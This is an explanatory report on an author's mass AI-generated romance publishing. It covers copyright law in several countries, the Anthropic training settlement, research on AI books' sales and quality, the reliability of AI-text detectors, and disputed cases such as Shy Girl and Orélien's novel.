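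The US Copyright Office has registered at least one image made entirely with AI, "A Single Piece of American Cheese", after first refusing it, according to Daily Journal's *Courts grapple with copyright limits as AI training lawsuits surge*. Its maker had regenerated the image one area at a time, and the registration covers the selection and arrangement of the pieces. A novelist who generated several versions of every paragraph and chose among them could make a similar claim. Hart worked in a somewhat similar way in early 2025. Drafting a whole book in one sequence is much faster, but probably gives her a weaker claim to the text.

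### Applying the rule to one of Hart's novels

American law treats each stage of Hart's process differently. She told AFP, in an interview published by The Straits Times, that the concept, characters and outline were her own work.

Nobody can own a book's concept, such as a rancher who falls for a city girl running from her past, even if they write every word by hand. In 1930 an American appeals court held that a film company was free to use the same premise as a play about a Jewish family and an Irish family whose children marry, and rejected the playwright's claim.

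Hart owns any outline she wrote herself, just as she would own a short story. Joshua Gans argues in *The US Copyright Office is Anti-Prompt* that the wording of a prompt may likewise qualify for copyright, even when the resulting picture doesn't. American courts also protect a plot if it is detailed enough. In the invented rancher novel, the rancher owes money to the man whose fraud the heroine reported, and she finds out about the loan in chapter 18. Someone who copied the finished book would also copy that chain of events, so a detailed outline is probably Hart's best claim to the story.

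That claim would not cover stock situations, such as a storm that strands the couple in a cabin, or any part of the outline that Claude wrote. Hart would need to have kept her own version to show which part that was. A court might also see even a detailed outline as a set of instructions. The Office cites a case in which a builder gave designers a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the result. The court held that he was not an author of their drawings.

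The AI-generated draft makes up most of the book, and Hart probably has no copyright in its wording, except where sentences from her own notes remain.

If Hart asks a model to fix the flat middle of a novel and it rewrites six chapters, she has no better claim to the new chapters than to the old ones, because her request is also a prompt.

A person can modify AI text enough to earn copyright in the changes, according to the Copyright Office's report, quoted in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (Sookman, 2025). Correcting commas or replacing a few overused words would not be enough, but rewriting a page probably would be. If one proofreader had handled all 371 books, they would have had time to rewrite about 6 percent of each, leaving about 47,000 words of a 50,000-word novel as the model wrote them.

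Hart might not own even those rewritten pages, which contain the only sentences in the book that a person wrote. In both the United States and South Africa, freelancers generally keep the copyright in what they write unless they sign it over. If Hart's proofreader is a freelancer who never did so, the proofreader may own those sentences.

### What a registration has to declare

Authors don't have to register a book to own its copyright, but registration helps them enforce it. American authors have to register before they can sue. It is unclear whether Hart would have to, because courts disagree about how the rule applies to foreign authors who publish online in many countries at once. American law also offers fixed damages, which can reach $150,000 per work for deliberate copying, but any author who wants them has to register before the copying starts or within three months of publication.

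An applicant for US copyright registration must exclude AI-generated material if there is more than a trivial amount of it. A brief statement is enough, and it doesn't have to list tools or percentages. The Copyright Office compares this to a new edition of a public-domain novel, where the publisher can claim the new introduction and illustrations but not the novel. The Office says it has registered thousands of works made with AI.

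The US Copyright Office began to cancel the registration of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* when it learned that Midjourney had made the pictures. It then issued a new registration for the text, which the author had written, and for the arrangement of text and pictures. Hart's position is almost the reverse, because models wrote the text of her books.

Registration would also undermine her policy of disclosing her AI use only to platforms that require it. The Office's public catalogue lists what each applicant excluded from the claim, so anyone who looked up one of her titles could learn that AI wrote it. Registering all 371 books at the standard $65 fee would cost about $24,000, more than four times the estimated cost of generating their text. No reporter has said whether Hart has registered any of them.

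### South Africa and the United Kingdom

South Africa's Copyright Act has a specific rule that the author of a computer-generated work is whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for creating it, according to the copy of the Act on internet-law.ru. The rule dates from 1992, three decades before ChatGPT, and lawyers disagree about who would count as the author now.

Chambers and Partners' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* says the author may be the person who entered the prompt, but calls this speculative because no South African court has tested it. Webber Wentzel's *Who owns an AI's "masterpiece"?* says the likely author is instead whoever programmed the AI system.

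Hart seems to have a better case than Anthropic. Anthropic made arrangements for Claude to exist, but it knew nothing about any particular novel. Hart chose the premise, set up the sequence of prompts, paid for the text and decided when the book was finished. In a 2006 dispute over the images in an arcade game, a British judge applying a similar rule favoured the programmer over the player, because the player had contributed nothing artistic. Hart contributes far more to a novel than a player does to a game's images.

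Even if a court preferred the programmer, Hart could point to her contracts. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both assign the customer whatever rights the company has in the output. But South African law requires a signed document to transfer copyright, and a court might not accept standard online terms as one.

Hart would also have to show that the novel is original. According to Adams & Adams' *Artificial Intelligence and IP*, originality under South African law depends on how much skill, effort and labour the author put into the work. This test helps her because she could count her market research, planning and the design of her system. In the United States, the Supreme Court has ruled that hard work alone is not enough for copyright.

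A South African copyright would not be enough for Hart to stop people from selling copies of her novels on Amazon's American store. Countries in the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, generally apply their own law to copying on their own territory. Hart might be able to stop someone from selling a copied novel in Cape Town but not in Chicago.

The United Kingdom has had nearly the same rule as South Africa since 1988. The South African article *Whose Work Is It Anyway?* contrasts the British approach with the American one and describes South Africa's position as unclear. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the British government said it would prefer to abolish its rule unless respondents showed that the rule did some good.

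### What a copier could do

In the United States, someone could probably take one of Hart's generated novels, cut the passages a person wrote, change the plot where it followed her outline closely, and sell the rest under a new title without infringing her copyright. Trademark law wouldn't help her much either. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that it doesn't stop a company from copying a work whose copyright has expired and selling it as its own.

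In practice, the copier wouldn't know which passages to cut. If they took human-written pages by mistake, they couldn't defend themselves by arguing that AI might have produced the same thing. Reed Smith's *This Is Not the Defense You're Looking For* explains that a court has rejected that defence. Most of Hart's pen names are secret, so the copier probably wouldn't know that the book was hers, and people assume that a new novel is under copyright. If the sales page carried an AI notice, copiers could tell which books are worth trying. This gives Hart another reason not to disclose her use of AI, although she hasn't mentioned that reason to reporters.

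Copying her books would also save very little money, because a complete first draft costs about $4 to generate. A copied book would start with no reviews or followers. A novel that reached Amazon's top 100 would be more tempting to copy.

If Hart found a copy, she could complain to the platform. American law encourages websites to remove material quickly when someone claims to own it, and websites rarely investigate who wrote it, so her complaint would probably work at first. But she would have to declare in good faith that the copy was unauthorised, and a person who knowingly makes a false claim can owe damages. If the copier objected, the website would, under the statutory procedure, restore the material after 10 to 14 working days unless Hart sued, and in court she would have to explain how she wrote the book.

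Hart's customers may have the most to lose. Her company has sold novels that are 90 percent complete, but it can't transfer the American copyright because there isn't one. If it sold the same draft to two people, neither could use copyright to stop the other from publishing it. They would have to rely on their contracts with the company.

### Why publishers hesitate

A publisher that buys a novel is mainly buying the exclusive right to sell it. Publishing contracts usually require the author to promise that the work is theirs and they own the rights. An author who generated most of a book with AI can't safely make that promise in the United States. A rival could reprint the generated text without paying, and a film studio or foreign publisher would have little reason to pay for a licence.

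Publishers make money from books that nobody owns, such as Jane Austen's novels, because those books are already famous and the publisher doesn't pay an advance for them. An unknown romance has neither advantage. Hart avoids the problem by publishing her own books, since she earns money from readers and doesn't need to sell the rights.

### The books the models learned from

Novelists also complain that AI companies trained their models on novels without asking. Three writers, including the thriller author Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic over this in 2024.

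In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission, because the purpose was to produce new text and not to replace the originals. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. But he ruled that it was not fair use for the company to download more than seven million pirated copies and keep them in a permanent library.

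The case then became a class action over the pirated books, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book before legal fees. *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (April 2026) reported that the settlement was still awaiting final approval. Anthropic had good reason to settle even though it had won on training. The class covered about 482,000 books, so damages could have ranged from about $360 million, at the legal minimum of $750 per book, to more than $72 billion at the maximum.

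The settlement paid for the pirated copies. It did not license future training or establish that authors have a right to refuse it. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that buys a novel, scans it and trains a model on it owes the author nothing. Other courts don't have to follow that ruling, and because the case settled, no appeals court would review it. In the same week as Alsup's ruling, another judge in his district ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* but was more sympathetic to the argument that AI books harm the market for human ones. The settlement doesn't cover OpenAI or xAI, whose models Hart also uses.

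Alsup compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write would produce too many competing books. Many novelists reject the comparison, because a school doesn't copy millions of books to build a commercial product. AI companies can also ask permission to use books. In 2024 HarperCollins, which owns Harlequin, offered some nonfiction authors $2,500 each for a three-year licence to train AI on a book.

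The settlement did not address what happens when a model's output copies a book, because the authors who sued had not claimed that Claude's output copied theirs. Under American law, a publisher can be liable for copying it didn't know about. If one of Hart's models reproduced a substantial passage from another romance, she could owe damages even if she had never read the passage. Imitating an author's general style is legal.

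Some of Hart's early novels could be among the books Anthropic pirated. A book qualified for payment only if it had been registered in time with the US Copyright Office, and large publishers register books more routinely than self-published authors do. Her AI-written novels can't qualify because she wrote them after Anthropic downloaded the pirated libraries in 2021 and 2022.

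## How good the books are and whether readers can tell

Hart answers people who call her novels slop by saying that they sell. "Readers don't read rubbish books; they return them," she told AFP in an interview carried by The Straits Times. BFM.ru's *ИИ-писательница из ЮАР Корал Харт* (2026) ("AI writer from South Africa Coral Hart") reports that she told a Russian radio station in November that slop existed before AI and will exist after it. People published plenty of bad novels before ChatGPT, but that doesn't show whether hers are good.

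### What sales and returns can show

A sale shows that the cover, description and price worked, since most buyers haven't read the book yet. Refunds are a poor test of a whole novel. Amazon generally gives Kindle buyers seven days to return a book, but after authors complained that some people were finishing novels and then returning them, it stopped giving automatic refunds to anyone who had read more than about a tenth. A low return rate is therefore mainly evidence about the opening chapters. A romance with a strong start and a flat middle would get few extra returns, and a reader who paid $2.99 may stop reading without asking for a refund.

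Kindle Unlimited subscribers have no purchases to return, but their reading is better evidence because Amazon pays authors for each page read. However, Amazon's reports show authors how many pages were read but not how many people borrowed the book. A total of 2,700 pages could mean that ten people finished a 270-page romance or that 54 people stopped at page 50.

The most useful figure would be the share of readers who finish the first book in a series and go on to the second, because those readers already know what the books are like. Hart drafts whole series, so she could calculate this share, but she hasn't published it.

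She could also publish the results of her experiment with minimally edited books. If readers bought fewer sequels to these books than to her carefully edited novels, that would support her claim that readers reject rubbish. If both kinds sold equally well, sales would not be a useful measure of quality.

No independent critic appears to have reviewed a book known to be Hart's. According to the headline of Wilkins's article, Hart calls her novels very high quality, but the article doesn't quote from any of them. A critic could start with the books under the pen name that the New York Times mentioned, but Hart says that name belonged to the experiment, so the critic would be judging her least careful work. For now, the evidence has to come from other people's AI books.

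### How AI books do on Amazon

In *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026), the largest study of such books, the economists Reimers and Waldfogel define a book's quality much as Hart does, as whatever makes people buy it. They took a random sample of e-books released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025 and ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of them through Pangram, an AI detector. They counted a book as AI unless Pangram rated the preview fully human. The share of AI books was close to zero until the end of 2022 and passed 60 percent during 2025.

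| Average per book | No AI detected | AI detected |
|---|---|---|
| Number of customer ratings | 81.9 | 5.9 |
| Stars out of five | 4.46 | 4.22 |
| Price | $16.53 | $7.93 |

The number of ratings closely tracks sales, but the first row exaggerates the gap because AI books are newer and have had less time to collect ratings. To correct for this, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated how many ratings each book would have after six years. By that estimate, AI books would have 61 percent fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. AI books also had worse sales ranks.

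The difference in ratings is small, about a fifth of a star within the same category and month. People who rated AI books mostly liked them. But the average leaves out many of the failures, because it excludes books that nobody rated, and readers who give up early may not leave a rating.

Much of the gap in ratings comes from differences in which authors use AI. Reimers and Waldfogel studied eight narrow categories, including romantasy, a blend of romance and fantasy. Authors who first published after 2022 used AI in more than 40 percent of their books, compared with about 10 percent for earlier authors. Among the earlier authors, the less successful used it more. When the economists compared AI books with other books by the same author, only 35 to 40 percent of the gap remained. In 2023, an author's AI books got about 35 percent fewer ratings than their other books, and the difference had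 narrowed by 2025.

That comparison comes closest to Hart's situation, since she had been in publishing for 14 years before she used AI. But the economists left out authors with more than ten books, so the comparison includes nobody with her output. They also tested only the opening of each book, so if an author wrote the first chapter without AI and generated the rest, the book would count as human-written.

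AI affected nonfiction on Amazon most, although the economists had expected the largest effect in romance, according to a news feature quoted by FlowingData. Travel and computer books had the highest shares of AI, while romance had one of the lowest.

Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that most of the new books are of little value to readers but that a minority are worth having. The increase in releases did not improve the 200 most popular new titles in a category each month, but it did improve the books ranked below them, because some of the additional titles found a modest readership. Using a model of how people choose books, they estimated that AI titles raised consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by about 7 percent in 2025, when the number of new books had tripled. In the latest version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, they describe the gain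 only as modest and have replaced "Quality" in the title with "Usage", which better describes what they measured.

In romance, Hart's genre, and in mystery, a large share of sales goes to books of middling quality, according to Conversable Economist's *How is AI affecting the quantity and quality of new books* (2026). Its author reads many such mysteries and thinks AI could have improved some of them. Still, *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026), which scanned whole self-published novels, attributes AI's effect on that market to scale rather than quality.

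### Blind comparisons with expert writers

Sales depend on covers, prices and an author's existing readers as well as on the writing. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports an experiment on the writing alone, in which people compared pairs of short passages without knowing who or what had written them.

The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing and paid them $75 per passage. Each passage had to imitate one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang, in no more than 450 words. The writers received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same material as a prompt. The 28 writers, who never rated their own work, and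 516 college-educated readers judged the passages.

In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a narrower set of texts. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into excerpts and had GPT-4o describe each excerpt. They then trained a separate copy for each author to turn the descriptions back into the original text. The median cost of training a copy and generating 100,000 words with it was $81.

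The table shows how often judges chose the AI passage. The odds ratios in brackets compare the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one. The percentages for the fine-tuned models come from the paper, and those for the prompted models are calculated from the odds ratios.

| Judges and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Expert writers, better writing | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
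| Expert writers, closer to the author's style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| General readers, better writing | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |

Fine-tuning changed the experts' minds partly because it removed clichés. When the models were only prompted, experts tended to reject the passages that a detector rated most likely to be AI-written, and the density of clichés explained part of this. General readers didn't mind such passages even before fine-tuning.

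Hart's books probably resemble the prompted passages, since no reporter has mentioned her fine-tuning a model. She could cheaply fine-tune one on the 90 novels she says she wrote without AI, and the result might sound more like her. But she sells to general readers, a group that slightly preferred the prompted passages anyway. That preference is the best evidence in her favour, and the models tested were already old when she gave her interviews in 2026.

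The general readers agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance, so their 57 percent reflects a wide range of tastes. The human writers were also imitating someone else, which may not bring out their best work. More importantly, 450 words is less than one percent of a 50,000-word novel. A judge reading a page and a half can't find a dropped plot thread or notice that every love scene follows the same pattern.

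A newer and much larger test had a similar result. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 readers took a blind New York Times quiz that asked them to choose between AI and human passages, and 54 percent preferred the AI text. The readers chose to take part, so they may not represent the public, and the passages were again short. No comparable blind test of whole novels seems to exist.

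### How a detector scores a book

Pangram is a neural network that its developers train to distinguish human texts from AI texts of similar length about the same subjects. It scores a long text by dividing it into passages, classifying each one and reporting how much of the whole appears to be AI-generated. A score of 78 percent therefore means that Pangram attributed about 78 percent of the text to AI, not that there is a 78 percent chance that the author used AI.

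An AI detector can miss AI text, or it can flag text that a person wrote, which is a false positive. Pangram claims a false positive rate of one in 10,000, and its competitor GPTZero claims to be 99 percent accurate, according to The Week's *When bots write books*.

Independent tests mostly support Pangram. Jabarian and Imas, two economists whom Reimers and Waldfogel quote, compared several detectors and found Pangram almost perfect on medium and long texts, even when they ran AI text through software designed to disguise it. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that Pangram identified 97 percent of the prompted passages and never flagged a human one, while GPTZero identified 91 percent. Reimers and Waldfogel's sample included 9,923 books from 2020 to 2022, almost all from before ChatGPT, and Pangram found AI in hardly any of them. Pangram's company helped them use the tool, but this check relies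 on publication dates, which the company didn't control.

Even a test for AI writing with a very low error rate harms some authors when people use it on enough books. Amazon was adding around 300,000 new e-books a month in late 2025. If people wrote 120,000 of those without AI, a test with a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly flag about 12 of them every month.

Fine-tuning evades detectors almost completely. Pangram caught only 3 percent of the passages written by fine-tuned models, and GPTZero caught none. Ordinary editing works less well because an editor has to change the wording throughout the book, and Hart's proofreader probably has time to rewrite only about 6 percent of a novel. Even if Pangram classified all of that as human, it would probably still flag most of the rest. Having an AI model revise the draft wouldn't help, since the result would still be AI text.

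Less reliable detectors can give a different result after tiny edits. The Week reports that Antonio Bricio, an engineering consultant, tested his science fiction manuscript with Originality.ai after several publishers had rejected the book. The program reported with 100 percent confidence that he had used AI. When he deleted a few sentences, it rated the manuscript 100 percent human.

A detector also examines only the wording, so it can't determine who invented the story. It could flag a book that a novelist wrote and then had Claude polish sentence by sentence, but it would pass a book that a novelist wrote in their own words from Claude's plot. Drafts are better evidence in a dispute. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, whose agent reportedly dropped her novel *Wild Horse Country* over suspected AI use, says she has drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove she wrote it, according to The Bookseller's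 *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

### How well people detect AI text

Most people do little better than chance at telling whether AI wrote a text. Dibia summarises six experiments in which 4,600 participants read short self-descriptions, such as those in online profiles, and identified the AI-written ones with 50 to 52 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 percent. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55 percent. Readers of poetry did worse than chance, at 46.6 percent, and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

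People who use language models for writing every day are much better at recognising AI-generated text. They identified AI-generated nonfiction with high accuracy and could point to the phrases that gave it away. An ordinary romance reader is therefore more likely to be fooled by Hart's novels than another author who uses Claude is. As more people use these models for their own writing, more of her readers may learn to recognise the style.

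Dibia's own September 2026 study covers suspicions that readers raised outside an experiment, in critical Amazon reviews. Readers suspected AI in 38 of the 863 reviews, or 4.4 percent. Dibia didn't know which books contained AI, so he can't say how many of those readers were right. At least two were wrong, because they accused books from 2018 and 2019, years before ChatGPT existed.

Reviewers who suspected AI complained more about shallow content and poor presentation than other critical reviewers did. Seven of them gave no evidence for their suspicion.

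Suspicion of AI authorship didn't seem to hurt sales, either. Half of the most prominent critical reviews of *The ChatGPT Millionaire* accused it of being AI-written, yet it kept a rating of 4.1 stars from more than 4,600 reviews. Across Dibia's sample, books that drew such accusations ranked about as high on the bestseller lists as books that didn't. But he sampled only bestsellers, so he would have missed any book that accusations had already driven off the lists.

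All of these books were nonfiction, where readers can spot factual errors or a photograph of the wrong plant. A romance has fewer mistakes of that kind to spot, but romance readers read many similar novels and might notice when the same phrases and names recur.

### *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* is about a young woman whose captor forces her to live as his pet. Ballard self-published it in February 2025. Hachette, one of the world's largest publishers, released it in Britain that November and planned an American edition for spring 2026.

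The Washington Times (2026) reports that the novel had positive reviews and thousands of ratings on Goodreads before people began to suspect AI. The critic Rachel Meghan gave it five stars on NetGalley, a site where reviewers get advance copies, and praised it again in the horror magazine *Rue Morgue*. Meghan later described herself as "an avid AI hater" who hadn't noticed anything, according to thehuman2ai's *A critic gave five stars to an AI-generated novel without knowing it* (2026).

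Publishers Weekly's review called the novel "lackluster" and said it had little new to offer, according to the magazine's *While AI discourse rages, publishing has more questions than answers* (2026). Readers had also been raising concerns for months about the prose and a lack of depth.

Hachette acted on the horror novel *Shy Girl* only after The New York Times approached it with evidence of AI use in March 2026. Max Spero, Pangram's founder, had tested the text and attributed 78 percent of it to AI, according to The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*. The Times used several detectors and found gaps in logic, melodramatic adjectives and too many groups of three. Hachette cancelled the American edition within about a day and withdrew the British one, which had sold about 1,800 copies, Pajiba's *Publisher Hachette cancels horror novel Shy Girl over suspected AI use*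 reports.

Ballard denies using AI and blames an editor for the passages in question. If she is right, the public may have been wrong to think she used AI, even if Pangram was correct about the text.

### Thélyson Orélien's novel

The Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien had even more success before suspicion arose. In 2026, his novel *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die") won the prize for best novel from the French bookselling chain Fnac, according to Kalache (2026) in *Monde du livre*. The Goncourt Academy, which awards France's most prestigious literary prize, then included it in its first selection of 16 novels. AFP calls this the shortlist, but the Academy chooses its finalists later.

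An anonymous account on X called "Balance ton Claude" (roughly, "Expose your Claude") accused Orélien of generating almost the entire book. Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C'était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) reports that an analysis with Pangram supported the accusation. Pangram's developer had no doubt that the text contained AI-generated writing, but acknowledged that the result was statistical and somewhat uncertain.

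On 25 September the Academy removed the novel, saying that AI had very probably produced most of it. Boursorama's *Thélyson Orélien sorti de la sélection du Goncourt après les accusations* (2026) reports that Orélien was also accused of plagiarism and that his Canadian publisher, Éditions du Boréal, had already suspended promotion of the book. In RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026), the Academy's president, Philippe Claudel, defended the decision by saying that the results from every detector agreed. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because developers train detectors on similar material and the detectors may make the same mistakes.

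Boréal had better evidence. On 21 October it announced that it had found traces of AI in the metadata of the novel's working files and was breaking with Orélien, according to Fabris's *Thélyson Orélien a utilisé l'IA pour écrire son roman* (2026). Metadata is information stored with a file, such as which program created or changed it. Unlike a detector score, it doesn't depend on a judgement of style. It can show that a writer used AI, but not how much of the text the AI wrote. In RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026), Orélien still insists that he wrote the book himself.

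Kalache criticizes the Academy and the detectors. She argues that people mixed up older plagiarism with the AI accusation, that institutions sacrificed one author to protect their authority, and that people are too quick to suspect Black intellectuals of fraud. Boréal's discovery weakens part of her case, but it came almost four weeks after the Academy acted.

### Do readers hate the book or the AI?

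Hart cited Orélien's case in asking AFP whether people who need an AI label to hate a book really hate the book. Many readers of *Shy Girl* disliked its prose without a label and suspected AI afterwards, much like the disappointed reviewers in Dibia's study.

Meghan and the people who gave Orélien the Fnac prize fit Hart's description better. They had read the text and approved of it, so if they now think less of it, the text itself can't be the reason. The label experiments found the same effect under controlled conditions.

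Orélien's case is still a poor test of attitudes to AI, because critics who withdrew their praise might have been reacting to the plagiarism or to what they saw as a lie about who wrote the book. A novel whose author openly credited the AI from the start would be a fairer test. If critics praised that book blind and then rejected it when they learned about the AI, only the AI could explain the change.

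Both cases are also known only because somebody became suspicious. Nobody can count the AI novels that critics have praised and no one has questioned, though Hart may well have written some of them.

Learning that AI wrote a book can also be a good reason to reconsider its quality. Critics often praise a novel for being original, which they can judge only by comparing it with other books. In the studies of plots and names, models kept producing the same kinds of story for different people. A critic who admired an unusual image or plot turn, and then learned that a model wrote it, would have reason to wonder how many other authors had received something similar. Originality matters more to a Goncourt jury than to most of Hart's readers, who choose a romance partly because they already know how it will end.

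## What mass AI publishing does to other writers

Hart asked the New York Times who would win if she could generate a book in a day and another writer needed six months. Before AI, some authors could publish that quickly by paying ghostwriters. Hart says she knows of authors who hire more than a dozen, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). Now that a model can draft a novel for a few dollars, many more people can afford to publish at that pace, and slower writers have to compete with them.

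### How new books can lower the earnings of old ones

Market dilution happens when many new substitutes enter a market and reduce what each existing book earns. Suppose 100 romances earn $100,000 a month, or $1,000 each. Then another 100 romances, written with AI, go on sale. Readers don't have twice as much time or money, so total spending rises only to $120,000. If the new books take $40,000 of that, the old ones share $80,000 and earn $800 each, although they are as good as before.

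The average across all the books can't show whether this has happened. If the new books had earned only the extra $20,000, the old ones would still make $1,000 each, but the average over all 200 books would be $600 either way. Finding dilution requires looking at the earnings of the human-written books separately.

### The study of 14,419 novels

Tuhin Chakrabarty, Xinyue Liu, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon published *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* in July 2026. They mention Hart's 200 novels as an example of mass production, but say that individual cases can't show what is happening to the whole market.

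The researchers sampled self-published genre novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, leaving out books that had hardly sold. About 60 percent of the final 14,419 are romances. They obtained the full texts from authors, libraries and Amazon, and ran every chapter through the AI detector Pangram. None of the books came with any disclosure to readers about AI text. One of the five biggest publishers supplied daily sales and prices through June 2026.

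The table divides the books by how much of their text Pangram flagged. All the figures cover each book's launch, meaning any advance orders and roughly the first 90 days on sale. Revenue is copies sold times price, before Amazon takes its share.

| Text flagged as AI | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue | Revenue per book, 2023 releases | Revenue per book, 2025 releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
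| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | $23,877 | $19,739 |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | $16,911 | $19,218 |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | $5,776 | $11,576 |

Among 2025 releases, books with more than 25 percent AI text earned 59 percent as much per book as those with no AI text, up from 24 percent two years earlier. This partly answers Hart's question. A writer who earns 41 percent less per book but publishes twice as many still earns more overall, provided the extra books don't take sales from each other.

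The shares of copies and revenue in the table combine launches from the whole period, including early 2023, when hardly anyone was publishing AI novels. In quarterly sales, books with more than 25 percent AI text rose from 0.2 percent of all copies at the start of 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The researchers also ranked the sampled books in each genre every week, and these books' share of the top 25 places rose from about 1 percent to 23 percent. The rankings cover only the sample, so they differ from Amazon's bestseller lists.

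The typical self-published novel earns much less than these averages suggest. The 2025 releases in the sample averaged 3,423 copies during their launch, while Hart's books averaged about 250 over all of 2025. The sample leaves out books that barely sold, which raises its average, and a few big sellers raise it further. Hart may also have counted only purchases, whereas the publisher's data don't separate purchases from Kindle Unlimited borrows.

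### The growth figures are misleading

News reports have focused on how much faster the number of books has grown than revenue. The main evidence in Rogelberg's Fortune article, *'They're likely to get squeezed'* (2026), is that the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold in three years, while revenue grew only 8.9-fold. The total number of books released grew even faster, 38.3-fold.

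Those multiples would look alarming even if the market had not changed, because the sample contains no books from before 2023. Every book was new in the sample's first quarter, but by the first quarter of 2026 most were older books that still sold a few copies.

Average earnings per book can fall without any author being worse off. Suppose 400 novels come out every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one. In the first quarter, 400 books earn $400,000. Three years later, 5,200 books are on sale and earn $880,000. The number of books has grown 13-fold and revenue only 2.2-fold, so the average book earns 83 percent less. A new novel still earns as much as one did at the start.

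Real releases must have increased for the total to grow 38-fold. But the multiples can't show how much of the fall in revenue per book came from competition and how much from books getting older. The launch figures avoid this problem because they compare new books with other new books.

### Human-written novels earned less

Novels with no AI text earned 17.3 percent less at launch in 2025 than in 2023. They sold 27 percent fewer copies each, but the average price per copy rose from $4.52 to $5.14. The increase suggests that AI did not force human authors into a price war, which should have lowered prices.

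The median book by revenue among those with no AI text lost only 4.6 percent, so most of the loss fell on books that sell better. The average still fell by 16.3 percent when the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme values, so a few bestsellers don't explain the loss. A self-published novelist who was making a living may have lost more than one who was earning little.

The decline also varied by genre. The table compares each genre's decline with the number of top 25 places in the sample that went to books with more than 25 percent AI text in the first quarter of 2026.

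| Genre | Top places held by AI books | Change in launch revenue for books with no AI text, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fantasy, supernatural and horror | 5.8% | +35.2% |
| Sports romance | 12.6% | −19.4% |
| General romance | 15.7% | −8.2% |
| Science fiction, adventure and dystopian | 15.7% | −4.2% |
| Speculative and adventure romance | 20.3% | −36.0% |
| General and contemporary fiction | 21.8% | −37.6% |
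| Crime and suspense romance | 24.3% | −35.3% |
| Mystery, thriller and crime | 33.5% | −37.1% |

Revenue fell in seven of the eight genres. The researchers rely most on the exception, fantasy and horror, where AI arrived last and was least common. They argue that if readers had simply started buying fewer self-published novels, sales should have fallen there too.

The rest of the table supports them at least as well. Human-written books lost between 35 and 38 percent in all four genres where AI books held more than a fifth of the top places. In the other four genres, they lost less than 20 percent or gained. But there are only eight genres, and the two columns aren't fully independent, because AI books can more easily reach a genre's top 25 when its human-written books do badly for some other reason.

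### Other explanations for the decline

The researchers call their findings associations because nobody could randomly assign AI books to some genres and not others. Something else may have changed between 2023 and 2025. Fantasy, for instance, includes LitRPG, stories set in worlds that work like role-playing games. A surge of interest in LitRPG could have raised fantasy sales even without AI. Launch revenue per book also rose in 2024 for all three groups, including books with no AI text, so demand also changes for reasons unrelated to dilution.

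Pangram's mistakes are unlikely to explain the fall. If it had missed many weak AI novels in 2025, they would have dragged down the average for supposedly human books. But the researchers calculated that the missed books would have to make up 17 percent of that group to cause the fall, even if they earned nothing, and 34 percent if they earned as much as the AI books Pangram caught. Pangram's developer reports that it misses 0.14 percent of AI texts. Authors who fine-tune a model can evade it far more often, but it is hard to believe that a sixth of self-published novelists do so.

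A more serious possibility is that successful authors switched to AI. Their books would then move from the human group to the AI group, lowering the human average and raising the AI average. The table of launch revenue shows both changes, but this switch could produce them even if no author who stayed with human writing lost revenue. Reimers and Waldfogel's finding that less successful authors were quicker to adopt AI counts against this explanation. A direct test would compare the 2023 and 2025 launches of each author who never used AI. The study compares groups of books instead, though the researchers could probably run this test with the data they already have.

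The study's sales records came from a large publisher, which would benefit if courts made AI companies pay for the books they train on, and the study helps that case. There is no sign that the publisher influenced the results, and the researchers have released their code. But outsiders can't get the raw sales data to repeat the analysis, so a second study using Amazon's own records would be valuable.

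On balance, some dilution is likely in the genres with the most AI publishing. The 17 percent figure is a poor estimate of its size because it also includes the effects of every other change in the market.

### Kindle Unlimited makes the competition more direct

The researchers compared genres where many books are in Kindle Unlimited with genres where fewer are. Human-written books' sales lead over AI books was 8.5 percentage points smaller in the genres with more Kindle Unlimited books, after adjusting for the month and for how common AI books were.

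Someone who buys novels individually might add a $2.99 AI romance to their usual purchases, so some of the money spent on it is new. But a subscriber who finishes eight novels a month has already paid, so if one of them is Hart's, she receives a share of the monthly pool that would have gone to another author.

The comparison covers only six genres, because the researchers dropped the two in the middle. Some other difference between those genres could have produced the gap, and the researchers don't claim that Kindle Unlimited caused it.

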